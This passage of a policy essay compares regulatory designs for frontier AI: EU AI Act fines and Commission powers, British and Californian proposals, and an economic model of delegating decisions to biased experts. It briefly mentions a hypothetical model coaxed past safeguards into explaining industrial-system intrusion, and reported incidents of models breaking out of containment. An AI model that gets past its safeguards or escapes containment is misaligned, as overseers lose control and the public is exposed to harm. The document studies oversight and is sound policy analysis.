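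The Commission's strongest powers over the model itself are in Article 93. It can request that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there). It can request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* uses the verb "request" throughout, but these requests work much like orders because a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine.

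The drafting leaves a gap, since the first of those powers covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. If a provider carelessly tests a model with systemic risk, the Commission cannot use that power to make it test properly. It can evaluate the model itself and, if the results are worrying enough, request measures to reduce the risk. It can also fine the provider for the infringement. Both routes take more work than telling the provider to redo its tests.

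If a provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, such as adding a new safeguard by a certain date, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The provider then avoids a dispute, and the Commission can enforce what it promised.

Providers also have procedural rights. Article 94 gives them the protections in an older EU regulation on product safety checks, so they must be told about proceedings against them and can respond and challenge decisions, according to *Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if they think the model's provider has broken the rules. The Commission described its channel for these complaints in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), two days before its powers began. These companies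 may notice faults that a laboratory test misses, because they see the model at work in their products every day.

### The size of the fine

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some press reports give a figure of 7%, including The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), which is about these providers. That is the Article 99 maximum for practices that the act bans outright in Article 5, such as social scoring. A model provider could face the higher figure only if it also broke one of the bans, for instance with a product built on its model.

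*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a provider that, intentionally or through negligence, broke the relevant rules, failed to answer a request for information or answered it misleadingly, refused access for an evaluation, or did not carry out a measure under Article 93. The Commission can therefore fine a company for refusing access without proving that its model is dangerous.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the offence. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine in full and cancel, reduce or increase it.

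The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of €500 million is €15 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum would be 30% of annual turnover. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 99 applies the lower of its two limits to small companies, but Article 101 has no such rule. A small developer would have to rely on the general requirement that a fine be proportionate.

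### An invented case

Suppose that a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion plans to train a model with 3×10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold. If the training lasts 90 days at a steady speed, it will pass 10²⁵ operations on day 30. But the company knows this as soon as it settles the plan and reserves the computers. Its two weeks to notify the Commission start then, so the Commission should hear about the model before training begins.

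With the notification, the company argues that its model will be an exception. It says trial versions did no better on tests of dangerous skills than models trained below the threshold. The Commission rejects the argument, saying that trial versions are a poor guide to the finished model. The company must now meet the four duties in Article 55. Instead of signing the Code of Practice, it sends the AI Office a description of its own testing methods.

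Some months after release, a maker of factory software that uses the model complains that the model will explain how to break into industrial control systems if a user words the question cleverly. The AI Office raises this in a dialogue, and the model's developer says the problem is minor. The Commission then requests the developer's incident records, and the developer leaves out several reports from customers. If the omission was deliberate or negligent, the Commission could already fine the developer.

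The AI Office consults the AI Board and evaluates the model. Its testers get past the safeguards with little effort, and the Commission requests a repair. The company refuses because the repair would make the model turn away too many harmless questions. After sending its preliminary findings and hearing the company, the Commission can impose a fine of at most:

3% × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

Since €1.2 billion is more than €15 million, the percentage sets the limit. The company can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which could reduce, cancel or raise it.

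The threat of a fine might not be enough to make the company repair the model. If the model brings in a quarter of the company's sales, or €10 billion a year, it earns about €27 million a day, and the maximum fine equals roughly 44 days of those sales. A company that expected a much smaller fine, years later, might find it cheaper to keep selling. The power to restrict or withdraw the model therefore matters, because a withdrawal ends sales in the EU, while a fine takes only some of the money the company makes from the offence.

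### Why supporters want powers

In *AI Act*, a page that explains the law to the public, the European Commission argues for binding rules on the grounds that existing law "is insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". It gives the example of a hiring decision, where it is hard to tell whether an AI system treated a rejected candidate unfairly if nobody can find out why it rejected them. The example is about products, but the same reasoning applies to the models behind them, since developers hold most of the evidence.

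A regulator with binding powers can penalize a company that refuses to cooperate. This matters most when a company has something to hide and would turn away a voluntary tester, provided the Commission suspects something and knows what to ask for. The Commission issued its first formal requests less than a month after its powers began. Mondaq, a legal commentary website, describes such requests as preliminary tools, which the AI Office can follow with its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient.

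Binding duties also apply to competitors. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that spends two months on tests may lose customers to a rival that skips them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Act puts the same duties on every provider that places a model of the same kind on the EU market, including companies from outside the EU. This removes some of the disadvantage of testing carefully. Some inequality remains, since providers of models released before August 2025 have an extra two years to comply, and a developer whose model falls just under the threshold can do much less testing than one whose model falls just above it.

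After a test, the Commission can require a repair, accept a binding commitment, limit sales or order a withdrawal, depending on the fault. The European design is clearly better here, at least on paper, because a private warning like AISI's will often be too weak and a sudden cut-off like Washington's in June 2026 too severe.

### ControlAI's plan for Britain

ControlAI, a British campaign group, wants to give AISI powers that go well beyond the Commission's. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* argues that advanced AI could cause human extinction, that some company leaders have said so, and that the safety commitments those companies made to governments in 2024 are still voluntary. ControlAI would make AISI an independent regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

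The regulator would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one before training any model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the EU, and would have to present plans for reducing risks and shutting the system down. Cloud companies and data centres would need a licence if their computers could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and would have to check who their customers were. A computer at that limit would take more than three years to reach 10²⁵ operations, so the rule would cover facilities far smaller than those needed to train a leading model. A company would also need a licence to build an application on a licensed model, but approval would be automatic unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

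ControlAI also wants to ban developers from making AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their intended environment, or improve other AI systems. A board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

The EU's law and ControlAI's plan both use a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Under the EU's law, a developer that passes it must give notice and take on some duties, but can carry on. Under ControlAI's plan, a developer would need permission before starting. That would prevent harm during training, such as a model escaping a test, which withdrawing a product cannot undo. It would also make a regulator's mistakes more serious. If the Commission wrongly includes a harmless model, its provider has to do extra testing, whereas a model wrongly refused a licence would never exist, and nobody could learn that the refusal was a mistake.

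Some of the bans would also be hard to apply. Read literally, a rule against AI systems that improve other AI systems could apply to a programmer who used a coding assistant to work on a new model. The regulator would have to decide which kinds of help were harmless. ControlAI expects the regulator's board and scientific advisers to make these decisions, which would give them wide discretion on questions where experts disagree.

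ControlAI presents its plan as something the British government had already promised, but the government's promise to put AISI on a statutory footing did not include licensing powers.

### A law with a slow start

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, acknowledges that delays to technical standards and to national supervision made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies had to prepare for rules without knowing exactly how to satisfy them.

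Those delays concerned high-risk AI systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, more than general-purpose models. National authorities share enforcement of the act with the Commission, which Marcelin (2026) calls a "hybrid enforcement model" in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. A slow government can therefore hold up the rules for systems in its own country. Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The Code of Practice also gave developers something to follow while they waited for a standard, which is a point in favour of combining binding duties with a voluntary way to meet them.

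The enforcement timetable for models was still slow. A model released in September 2025 was on the market for almost eleven months before the Commission could enforce any of its provider's duties. By contrast, a voluntary tester can begin as soon as a company agrees.

The steps in a case take time as well. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, give the provider a deadline for access, run the tests and write up the results. A fine requires preliminary findings and a hearing. By then, a developer that releases new models every few months might have replaced the model under investigation. The Commission could move faster in an emergency, because the dialogues are optional and Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before a request to restrict or withdraw a model. The request only has to be "necessary and appropriate". It is unclear whether the Commission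 would use that wording to make a quick decision on incomplete evidence.

### Counting operations

The computation threshold is useful because more computation has tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer can measure it in advance. Recital 111 says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risks. Computation predicts capabilities better than risks. Two models trained with the same number of operations may have very different safeguards, and one may be available to anyone while the other is used in a few hospitals.

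The threshold's link to capability also weakens over time. If a new method halves the computation needed to train an equally capable model, a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations will need only 5×10²⁴ and fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, the threshold still covers models above it that are no longer among the most advanced. The Commission's own explanation of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models at any given time, which a fixed threshold cannot track.

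Article 51(3) of the act requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. But the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council then normally have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An update could therefore take half a year or more, not counting the time needed to agree on a new number.

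A provider must notify the Commission whenever its model has high-impact capabilities, even if the model is below the computation threshold. Such a model has no number to check, so the provider has to judge its capabilities for itself, and it has an interest in deciding that they are not high-impact. The Commission can designate a model that the provider did not report, but only after someone has noticed it.

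A compute threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, but a poor test of whether they are dangerous. The AI Act mostly uses it to select models for scrutiny, since the Act allows exceptions in both directions and the Commission must point to more than computation before it can request measures to reduce a risk. ControlAI's proposal relies on the threshold much more. A developer just above it would need a licence to start training, while one just below could train freely unless its model had a forbidden ability.

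### Decisions that must survive a court

A legal power changes the kind of evidence experts need. A tester at AISI can tell a company that a safeguard seems weak without being sure, and the company can look into it with little effort. If the AI Office wants the Commission to require a repair, its evaluation has to support a "serious and substantiated concern", and the company's lawyers and scientists will look for weaknesses in it.

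At this stage, unlike at classification, doubt helps the company. Suppose three specialists evaluate a model. One believes it could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen, another thinks it only repeats what is in textbooks, and the third wants more tests. An adviser can report all three opinions and leave a minister to decide. The Commission can also consider all three, but if it acts on the first, it has to explain why the other two were not enough to dispel the concern. This is harder the more experts disagree, and they often disagree most about early warnings of new dangers.

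This might make officials too cautious. They might wait for stronger evidence, choose smaller fines or prefer cases about missing documents, which are easier to prove than dangerous capabilities. The Commission has said that dialogues come first and that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". This could reflect too much caution, or it could be because talking is cheaper and quicker than litigation and usually works. Starting with large fines would not make a regulator better at judging AI models.

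The risk of losing in court has advantages too, because it forces the Commission to write down its reasons, show them to the company and correct its mistakes before it acts. Companies have less to fear from an expert who overestimates a risk if that expert must convince a court. None of these checks applies to AISI's private advice, though AISI's mistakes do less harm because a company can ignore the advice.

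Fines may also make companies cautious. An incomplete answer can cost a provider up to 3% of turnover, so it has good reason to have lawyers read every reply, as defenders of AISI predicted. The dialogues are meant to keep engineers talking, but engineers know that the official hearing their worries works for the office that may later prepare a case against their company. The Commission says it has received information from providers and held dialogues with them since 2025. For most of that time it could not fine anyone, so this early cooperation is weak evidence of how open companies will be now that it can.

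### Companies that stay away

According to the *General FAQ*, the duties for models begin when a model first becomes available on the EU market, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or another product. They also apply when a developer builds the model into its own software. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

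A company can still keep a model out of Europe, or release it there months later than elsewhere. Either choice may be sensible if the company has not finished its documentation or expects a long argument about its safeguards. Europeans would then go without a useful product, and their hospitals and banks might have to wait for tools that could help them find faults in their own software. A criminal in another country could still use the model to attack a European network, and the Commission would have lost its best means of learning about the model.

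The fine is a strong threat to companies that depend on European customers, but it may drive away those that have few. If the invented company earned €8 billion of its €40 billion turnover in the EU, a maximum fine of €1.2 billion would cost it 15% of a year's European sales, which is painful but no reason to leave. If it earned only €800 million there, the same fine would exceed a full year of European sales, because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover. The company might well decide that the European market was not worth the risk.

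The same limit applies to withdrawal, the strongest measure in the act. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can switch off access for European users, but it cannot take back copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A recall of such a model would mainly stop new downloads from official sources. The useful time to act on open-weight models is therefore before release, but Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no general power to delay a release until it has finished its tests.

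## The case for keeping testers and regulators apart

Britain has skilled testers who cannot order a developer to do anything. In the EU, the office that tests a model also prepares the case for fining its developer. Under a third design, scientists test models and report what they find, a separate regulator enforces the rules, and elected ministers decide how much risk the country should accept. A committee of MPs recommended this design for Britain in November 2026, and the Tony Blair Institute had argued for parts of it in 2024. Supporters hope that developers will keep talking openly to the scientists because the scientists can't punish them. That may be hard, since the regulator will want to know what the scientists have found.

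### The MPs' plan for a new regulator

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry into AI security risks on 13 October 2026. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns, and the MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The companies said they would not release unsafe models. But they set different safety thresholds, and each judged for itself whether its models met them, the Society for Computers and Law, a British technology law body, reported.

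Five weeks later the committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks. Five concern what outsiders can find out. No British law gives testers access to models, makes developers submit their safety claims to independent checks, requires safety evidence before a release or obliges companies to report incidents, and whistleblowers have too little legal protection. Three concern the power to act. Britain has weak controls on how companies train, test and use models internally, no power to halt a release, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models. The last two are that the government has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, and that people harmed by AI lack good routes to redress.

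The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service if its risks were out of control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. Evaluators would reassess a system if its abilities, safeguards or uses changed significantly.

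Such a regulator could step in earlier than the European Commission, which has no general power to hold back a model until the Commission has finished its tests. It would control developers less tightly than the regulator ControlAI wants, because a company could begin training without a licence and carry on unless the regulator intervened.

AISI would get none of these powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee attributes the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and its ability to hire talented people, and wants to protect both. But it points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The regulator would provide those guarantees, and AISI would keep its relationships with the companies.

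The MPs accept that British law has limited reach. Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could delay the British launch of an American service, but it could not stop a Chinese company from putting an open-weight model online for anyone to download. The committee therefore also wants an international convention on AI safety, but says ministers should not wait for one before acting at home.

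### Deciding how much risk to accept

Under the committee's plan, ministers set the limits because they answer to Parliament, and AISI gives them the technical evidence. The committee says that firms, the public and Parliament should know who set a limit, what evidence supports it, how to challenge it and who acts when a company breaches it. In the EU, the Commission does nearly all of this, except for hearing appeals against its own decisions.

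The case for separating testers from regulators relies on a distinction between facts and values. Scientists are better than ministers at determining how much a model helps an amateur with a dangerous experiment. But expertise in biology gives them no special authority to decide how much help is too much, because that depends on what people value.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Suppose AISI asks 200 volunteers to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one, and half of them use the model. If 10 of the 100 without the model succeed and 16 of the 100 with it do, the model seems to raise the success rate by 6 percentage points. With groups this small, though, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of 3 points and a rise of 15. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the plausible range would be a rise of 3 to 9 points.

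Suppose that ministers have banned models that raise the success rate by more than 5 points. Neither test settles whether this model breaks the limit. After the small test, a minister might hear that AISI had found no clear effect, and after the large one, that the model clearly helped amateurs. The difference comes from how many people the scientists chose to test, which may have depended on their budget. Ministers who set a limit should therefore also decide how certain the scientists must be, and whether a doubtful result counts for or against the company. Under the AI Act, doubt counts against the provider at classification and in its favour later. The committee's plan would also need a rule for doubtful results.

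Ministers have biases too. A government that wants investment may prefer a lenient limit, and the committee puts the possible gain from AI at up to £400 billion a year after ten years. But if ministers publish the limit, voters and MPs can criticise it and later remove the people who set it. They would find it much harder to notice a lenient assumption inside a scientific test. This is a good reason to give ministers the decision, provided they make it. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. According to Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that AISI's role was to build an evidence base to inform government decisions. That describes AISI's part in the committee's plan, but the government had not set any limits.

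### What the government has said

The government normally replies to a select committee within two months, so its answer to *Guardrails for growth* is due in mid-January 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has announced measures that overlap with the committee's plan. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs, that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. 10 Downing Street added that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

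Burnham also called for international agreement on four "guardrails". People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The second and third correspond to the gaps the committee identified in incident reporting and independent verification, but Burnham presented them as goals for an international agreement, which may take years and may not bind companies.

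His announcements strengthen two of the design's three parts. The Cabinet committee gives ministers a place to decide how much risk to accept, and AISI gets more scientific work. He did not announce an enforcer alongside them, the part companies would notice most.

Parliament does not agree on the design. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, also called for an AI law. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator "to set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The regulator would also test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026, *AI & Human Rights*). It would combine all the jobs that *Guardrails for growth* keeps apart.

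One reason for the difference is that the human rights committee was concerned with AI in every part of life, including software that monitors employees and wrongly gets them disciplined. Investigating such harm usually requires no secret knowledge from a developer's engineers, so the regulator loses less if developers become less open with it. Ludlam and her colleagues, who are lawyers, object that a single body might lack the specialist knowledge to oversee both hospitals and law firms. A separate tester for frontier models would not solve that problem, since AISI's scientists know no more about hospitals than a single regulator would.

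### A trusted laboratory

The Tony Blair Institute argued in a September 2024 paper that AISI should be kept out of regulation. The government was then drafting an AI bill that it never introduced. The paper followed discussions with people from industry, academia and civil society. It compared AISI with NIST in the United States and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible for measurement standards. People trust both for their technical skill, and neither is a regulator.

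Under the institute's plan, AISI would become an independent body with its own legal basis, "with operational freedom and limited political control". The institute thought this would keep AISI's relationship with industry productive. AISI would develop ways of testing models, promote international standards and help others carry out assessments. It would not do every test required by law, because the institute thought companies should be responsible for showing that their products are safe, perhaps by paying independent assessors.

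The paper cites two precedents from British data policy. The government planned to make its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent but never did, and the Tony Blair Institute thinks this made the centre less effective. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' health data, is legally independent of the health department and issues guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. These examples show that Britain can separate advice from regulation. They are weaker evidence that separation encourages candour, because the guardian does not rely on a few companies to let her examine secret products before they go on sale.

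The institute wanted a narrow law on frontier AI safety that would turn developers' voluntary commitments into legal duties, applying at first only to well-funded developers. It thought that Britain might eventually need a new regulator, though the people it consulted disagreed about when. Until then, ministers might hold some powers. The MPs' 2026 plan was similar, except that they wanted the regulator in the next parliamentary session.

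Some of the paper's contributors came from industry, which has an obvious interest in a government tester without powers. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the paper doesn't measure how much less open companies would be with AISI if it were a regulator. The claim rests mostly on a plausible view of how companies behave.

### Europe's scientific panel

The EU's AI Office both tests models and prepares enforcement decisions, but it gets scientific advice from a separate panel of independent scientists. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the Commission selects the panel's members for their current expertise in AI, and they must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, must keep what they learn confidential and must publish a declaration of their interests. A 2025 Commission regulation set up the panel with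 up to 60 members, and the Commission appointed them in June 2026.

The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a qualified alert under Article 90. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact point at the provider. The panel can include information it has gathered on its own initiative.

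Only the panel, not an individual member, can formally warn the AI Office, so a scientist who spots a danger early must first persuade colleagues. This filters out weak warnings but could delay a correct one, because experts are likely to disagree about a new danger.

Once an alert arrives, the Commission must inform the AI Board before it uses its powers to investigate, which include demanding documents and evaluating the model. The Commission can also designate the model as a systemic risk. But it is not obliged to investigate or designate, so the panel has no formal authority over the result. The panel's influence comes from its written reasons, which could embarrass the Commission if it ignored the warning and the model then caused harm.

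The European Commission's account of the panel's work up to late November 2026 mentions no qualified alert, but the panel has already taken part in enforcement. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, and then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned incidents in which the companies had lost control of their models. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed.

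The members first met in person on 23 November, in Brussels. In the morning the AI Office told them about its first enforcement actions and the priorities it needed scientific advice on, and invited them to suggest topics of their own. In the afternoon they discussed what to work on first: evaluation methods, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

The panel is closer to the regulator than its formal independence suggests. It helped write questions that a company must answer truthfully or risk a fine. This makes good use of its expertise, because an official without technical training might not know which details of an escape matter. But an engineer at one of those companies has little reason to see panel members as neutral scientists she can confide in. The EU has protected the scientists from pressure by companies and governments, but has done much less to make companies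 see them as separate from the regulator.

### American designs

Gottheimer and Lawler's US bill, the American AI Security Act, would tie testing to regulatory control more closely than the EU does. In compulsory reviews, the NSA would check models for abilities that could enable serious cyber-attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and developers would have to resubmit a model after substantial modifications. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, so its advice would work much like an order. Elected politicians would have little say in whether a given risk was acceptable.

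The rule letting a company release its model if the government misses the deadline protects developers from indefinite delay by the agency, and it means that doubt does not automatically stop a launch. But the most complicated models would take longest to examine, so they would be the most likely to reach the public without a finished review. Much would also depend on when the review period began. If a company could start it before handing over all its documents, it could gain from being slow to provide the rest.

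MeriTalk reported that Gottheimer defends a government review because outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. The argument is strong for weapons, since some of the relevant knowledge is secret. It supports having the government run the tests, but not having the same agency decide on release. The bill would separate one task by having the Commerce Department write the regulations.

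US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner want an AI safety board. Such a board would keep testing apart from enforcement if another body ran the tests and the board judged the results, as a court weighs expert testimony. It would combine the two if it employed the testers and issued the orders itself.

A proposal from California is closer to the British committee's. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor. Independent auditors would test models, and state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). California would license the auditors and could revoke the licence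 of any that lacked independence or skill. The state legislature has not yet turned the recommendations into law.

The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. At a California Senate hearing in October, Saurous said that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep using them, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

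This is one person's account, but that person works in the trade and was speaking against their own interest. Separating a tester from the regulator does not remove the pressure if the tester still needs the company's permission to come back. AISI has no commercial reason to please developers, as an opinion column in Mint noted, but it too needs their permission. The British committee's regulator could solve this by ordering companies to admit evaluators, who could then report bad news without fear of losing access.

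### The tester as informant

Keeping testers apart from regulators protects candour only if companies believe the tester will keep what they say confidential. But a regulator that never learns what the tester found has to repeat the tests or act without them. Supporters of separation have not fully dealt with this conflict. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to have a mandate to share information with regulators and the public, for defined purposes and with respect for trade secrets, partly to help regulators hold developers to their safety commitments. A company could reasonably conclude that what it told AISI might reach a regulator.

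A simple calculation shows what a company might weigh up. Suppose its engineers suspect that a safeguard is weak, and AISI's help in finding the fault would be worth £5 million to the company. If the regulator learned about the fault, it would delay the launch, at a cost of £100 million. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that the regulator will find out if it tells AISI, and no chance if it keeps quiet. Telling AISI would then cost, on average:

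30% × £100 million = £30 million

That is six times what the help is worth, so the company says nothing. Suppose instead that the regulator has other sources, such as incident reports and whistleblowers, and would have a 27% chance of finding out anyway. Telling AISI then adds only 3 percentage points to the risk, at an average cost of £3 million, so the company is better off asking for help.

In this example, information was equally likely to pass from AISI to the regulator both times. The company's decision changed because of how much the regulator could discover without AISI. A company that also cares about safety for its own sake will be more willing to talk than these calculations suggest, but the effect is in the same direction. Other legal duties could therefore make a tester's work easier. California's panel, for example, wants companies to report critical safety incidents within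 48 hours instead of 15 days. A company has less reason to hide an incident from AISI if it must report it anyway.

The same duties are less useful for bringing out an engineer's half-formed suspicions, which no law could sensibly require her to report. Voluntary testers value this sort of information most, but a company's lawyers might well tell her to keep it to herself, and her employer may already discourage her from sharing it. Former employees told the British committee about commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties for speaking out, so AISI may learn less today than its friendly relations with the companies suggest. Both the British committee and California's panel want stronger protection for whistleblowers, which would let engineers report concerns without going through their managers.

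American aviation has a tested way of separating reports from punishment. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, has promised not to use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The scheme works partly because there are so many pilots that an anonymous report is hard to trace. A report on one of the half-dozen leading AI models would be easy to trace even with the names removed. A pilot's mistake is also usually over by the time the pilot reports it, while a fault in a model remains until the company repairs it.

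Separation may protect AISI better if the institute passes on general findings rather than individual cases. It could tell ministers that a certain kind of safeguard fails in most models, or that a new test predicts dangerous abilities well, without naming a company. Ministers could use these findings to set limits, and the regulator could send other evaluators to check each model. The committee's plan allows for this, since it calls for evidence from AISI about limits and separately mentions independent evaluators with access to models. The drawback is that two groups would examine the same model, and few scientists can do this work.

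Another benefit of separation, which doesn't depend on secrecy, is that scientists who don't have to prepare a case for court can report their disagreements in full. Ministers and regulators would then see more of those disagreements, if they were willing to read about them.

The arrangement would come under most strain if AISI found, during a private test, that a model was over the limit and the company refused to fix it. If AISI kept quiet, ministers would one day have to explain why it had not told the regulator, which could have stopped the danger. Governments are unlikely to accept that risk for long. Parliament could deal with this in advance by listing the few findings that AISI must pass to the regulator, such as a breach of a published limit, and keeping everything else confidential. Companies would then be less open with AISI about their worst faults, but a private warning that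 a company can ignore gives little protection against those faults anyway.

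## When it pays to let a biased expert decide

The British MPs want scientists to supply the evidence and ministers to make the decisions. But scientists who want something different from the ministers have a reason to shade what they report. Letting the scientists decide would remove that reason, but ministers would then get the decisions the scientists prefer. Economists have studied these two problems since the late 1970s in models simple enough to solve exactly. In the best-known model, whenever an expert's advice would contain any information, the decision-maker does better to let the expert decide than to ask for advice. Letting the expert decide within legal limits works better still. Both results depend on assumptions that AI policy meets only in part.

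### Why a biased expert's advice is vague

Suppose a minister has to decide how strictly to treat a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (no conditions) to 1 (no release). Her decision is y, and m is the strictness she would choose if she knew everything the expert knows. The expert knows m. She initially considers every value of m from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her loss is (y − m)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The expert is more cautious and would like y to be m + b, so his loss is (y − m − b)². They both know the size of his bias, b.

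Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed conversations of this kind, in which the expert's words cost him nothing and the minister cannot check them. Economists call this cheap talk. Exact reports do not last in such a conversation. If the minister believed any number she heard, the expert would report m + b. If she learned to subtract b, he would add 2b, and so on without end. Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert can credibly report only which part of the scale m lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such reports are possible, but confirmed the theorem.)

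In the simplest case the expert has two messages, "low risk" and "high risk", and says "low" when m is below some point a. On hearing "low", the minister knows only that m is between 0 and a, so she chooses the middle, a/2. On hearing "high", she chooses (1 + a)/2. The expert will use the words as agreed only if he has no preference between them when m is exactly a. At that point he wants a + b, which must therefore lie halfway between her two choices:

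a + b = a/2 + 1/4, so a = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff a is 0.3, so the expert says "high risk" in 70% of cases. The minister knows this and responds to "high" with a strictness of only 0.65. If m is 0.95 for some model, the expert has no stronger word that the minister would believe. A lenient expert with a bias of −0.1 says "low risk" for everything up to 0.7. Both experts misreport by using one word for too wide a range of cases, and an outsider would struggle to point to any single false statement.

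The minister's average loss when she knows only that m lies in a range of width w is w²/12, and m falls in that range with probability w. Each range therefore adds w³/12 to her expected loss. With two messages, the total is:

[a³ + (1 − a)³] / 12 = 1/48 + b²

With more messages, each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it to keep the expert honest. The ranges must add up to 1 and the narrowest must have some width, which is possible with N messages only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. Adding up the losses gives the general formula:

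1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

An expert with a bias of 0.02 can use five messages, while one with a bias of 0.1 can use only two. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the expert says "high risk" whatever he has seen, so the minister learns nothing.

### Letting the expert decide

If the minister lets the expert decide, the expert chooses m + b every time. The decision always misses the minister's ideal by b, so her loss is b². *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compared this loss with the loss from relying on advice. The table gives the minister's expected loss for three sizes of bias, using the most informative advice possible. The last column gives her loss when the expert decides within a limit.

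| Bias (b) | Advice | Full delegation | Delegation with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Full delegation is better for the minister than advice whenever the advice carries any information. With two messages, her loss is b² plus 1/48 if she takes advice, and only b², the loss from the expert's bias, if she delegates. With more messages, the loss from advice is b² multiplied by a number larger than one, plus a term for vagueness. The vagueness arises because the expert can use only a few broad words, and the multiple of b² arises because the ranges those words cover must be unequal to keep him honest. The unequal ranges alone cause a loss at least as large as the one his bias would cause under delegation.

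Delegation has its largest proportional advantage over advice when the expert is nearly unbiased. With a bias of 0.02, a minister loses 0.0065 by taking advice and 0.0004 by delegating, about a sixteenth as much. This may surprise a minister who thinks she can safely keep the decision when her adviser almost agrees with her.

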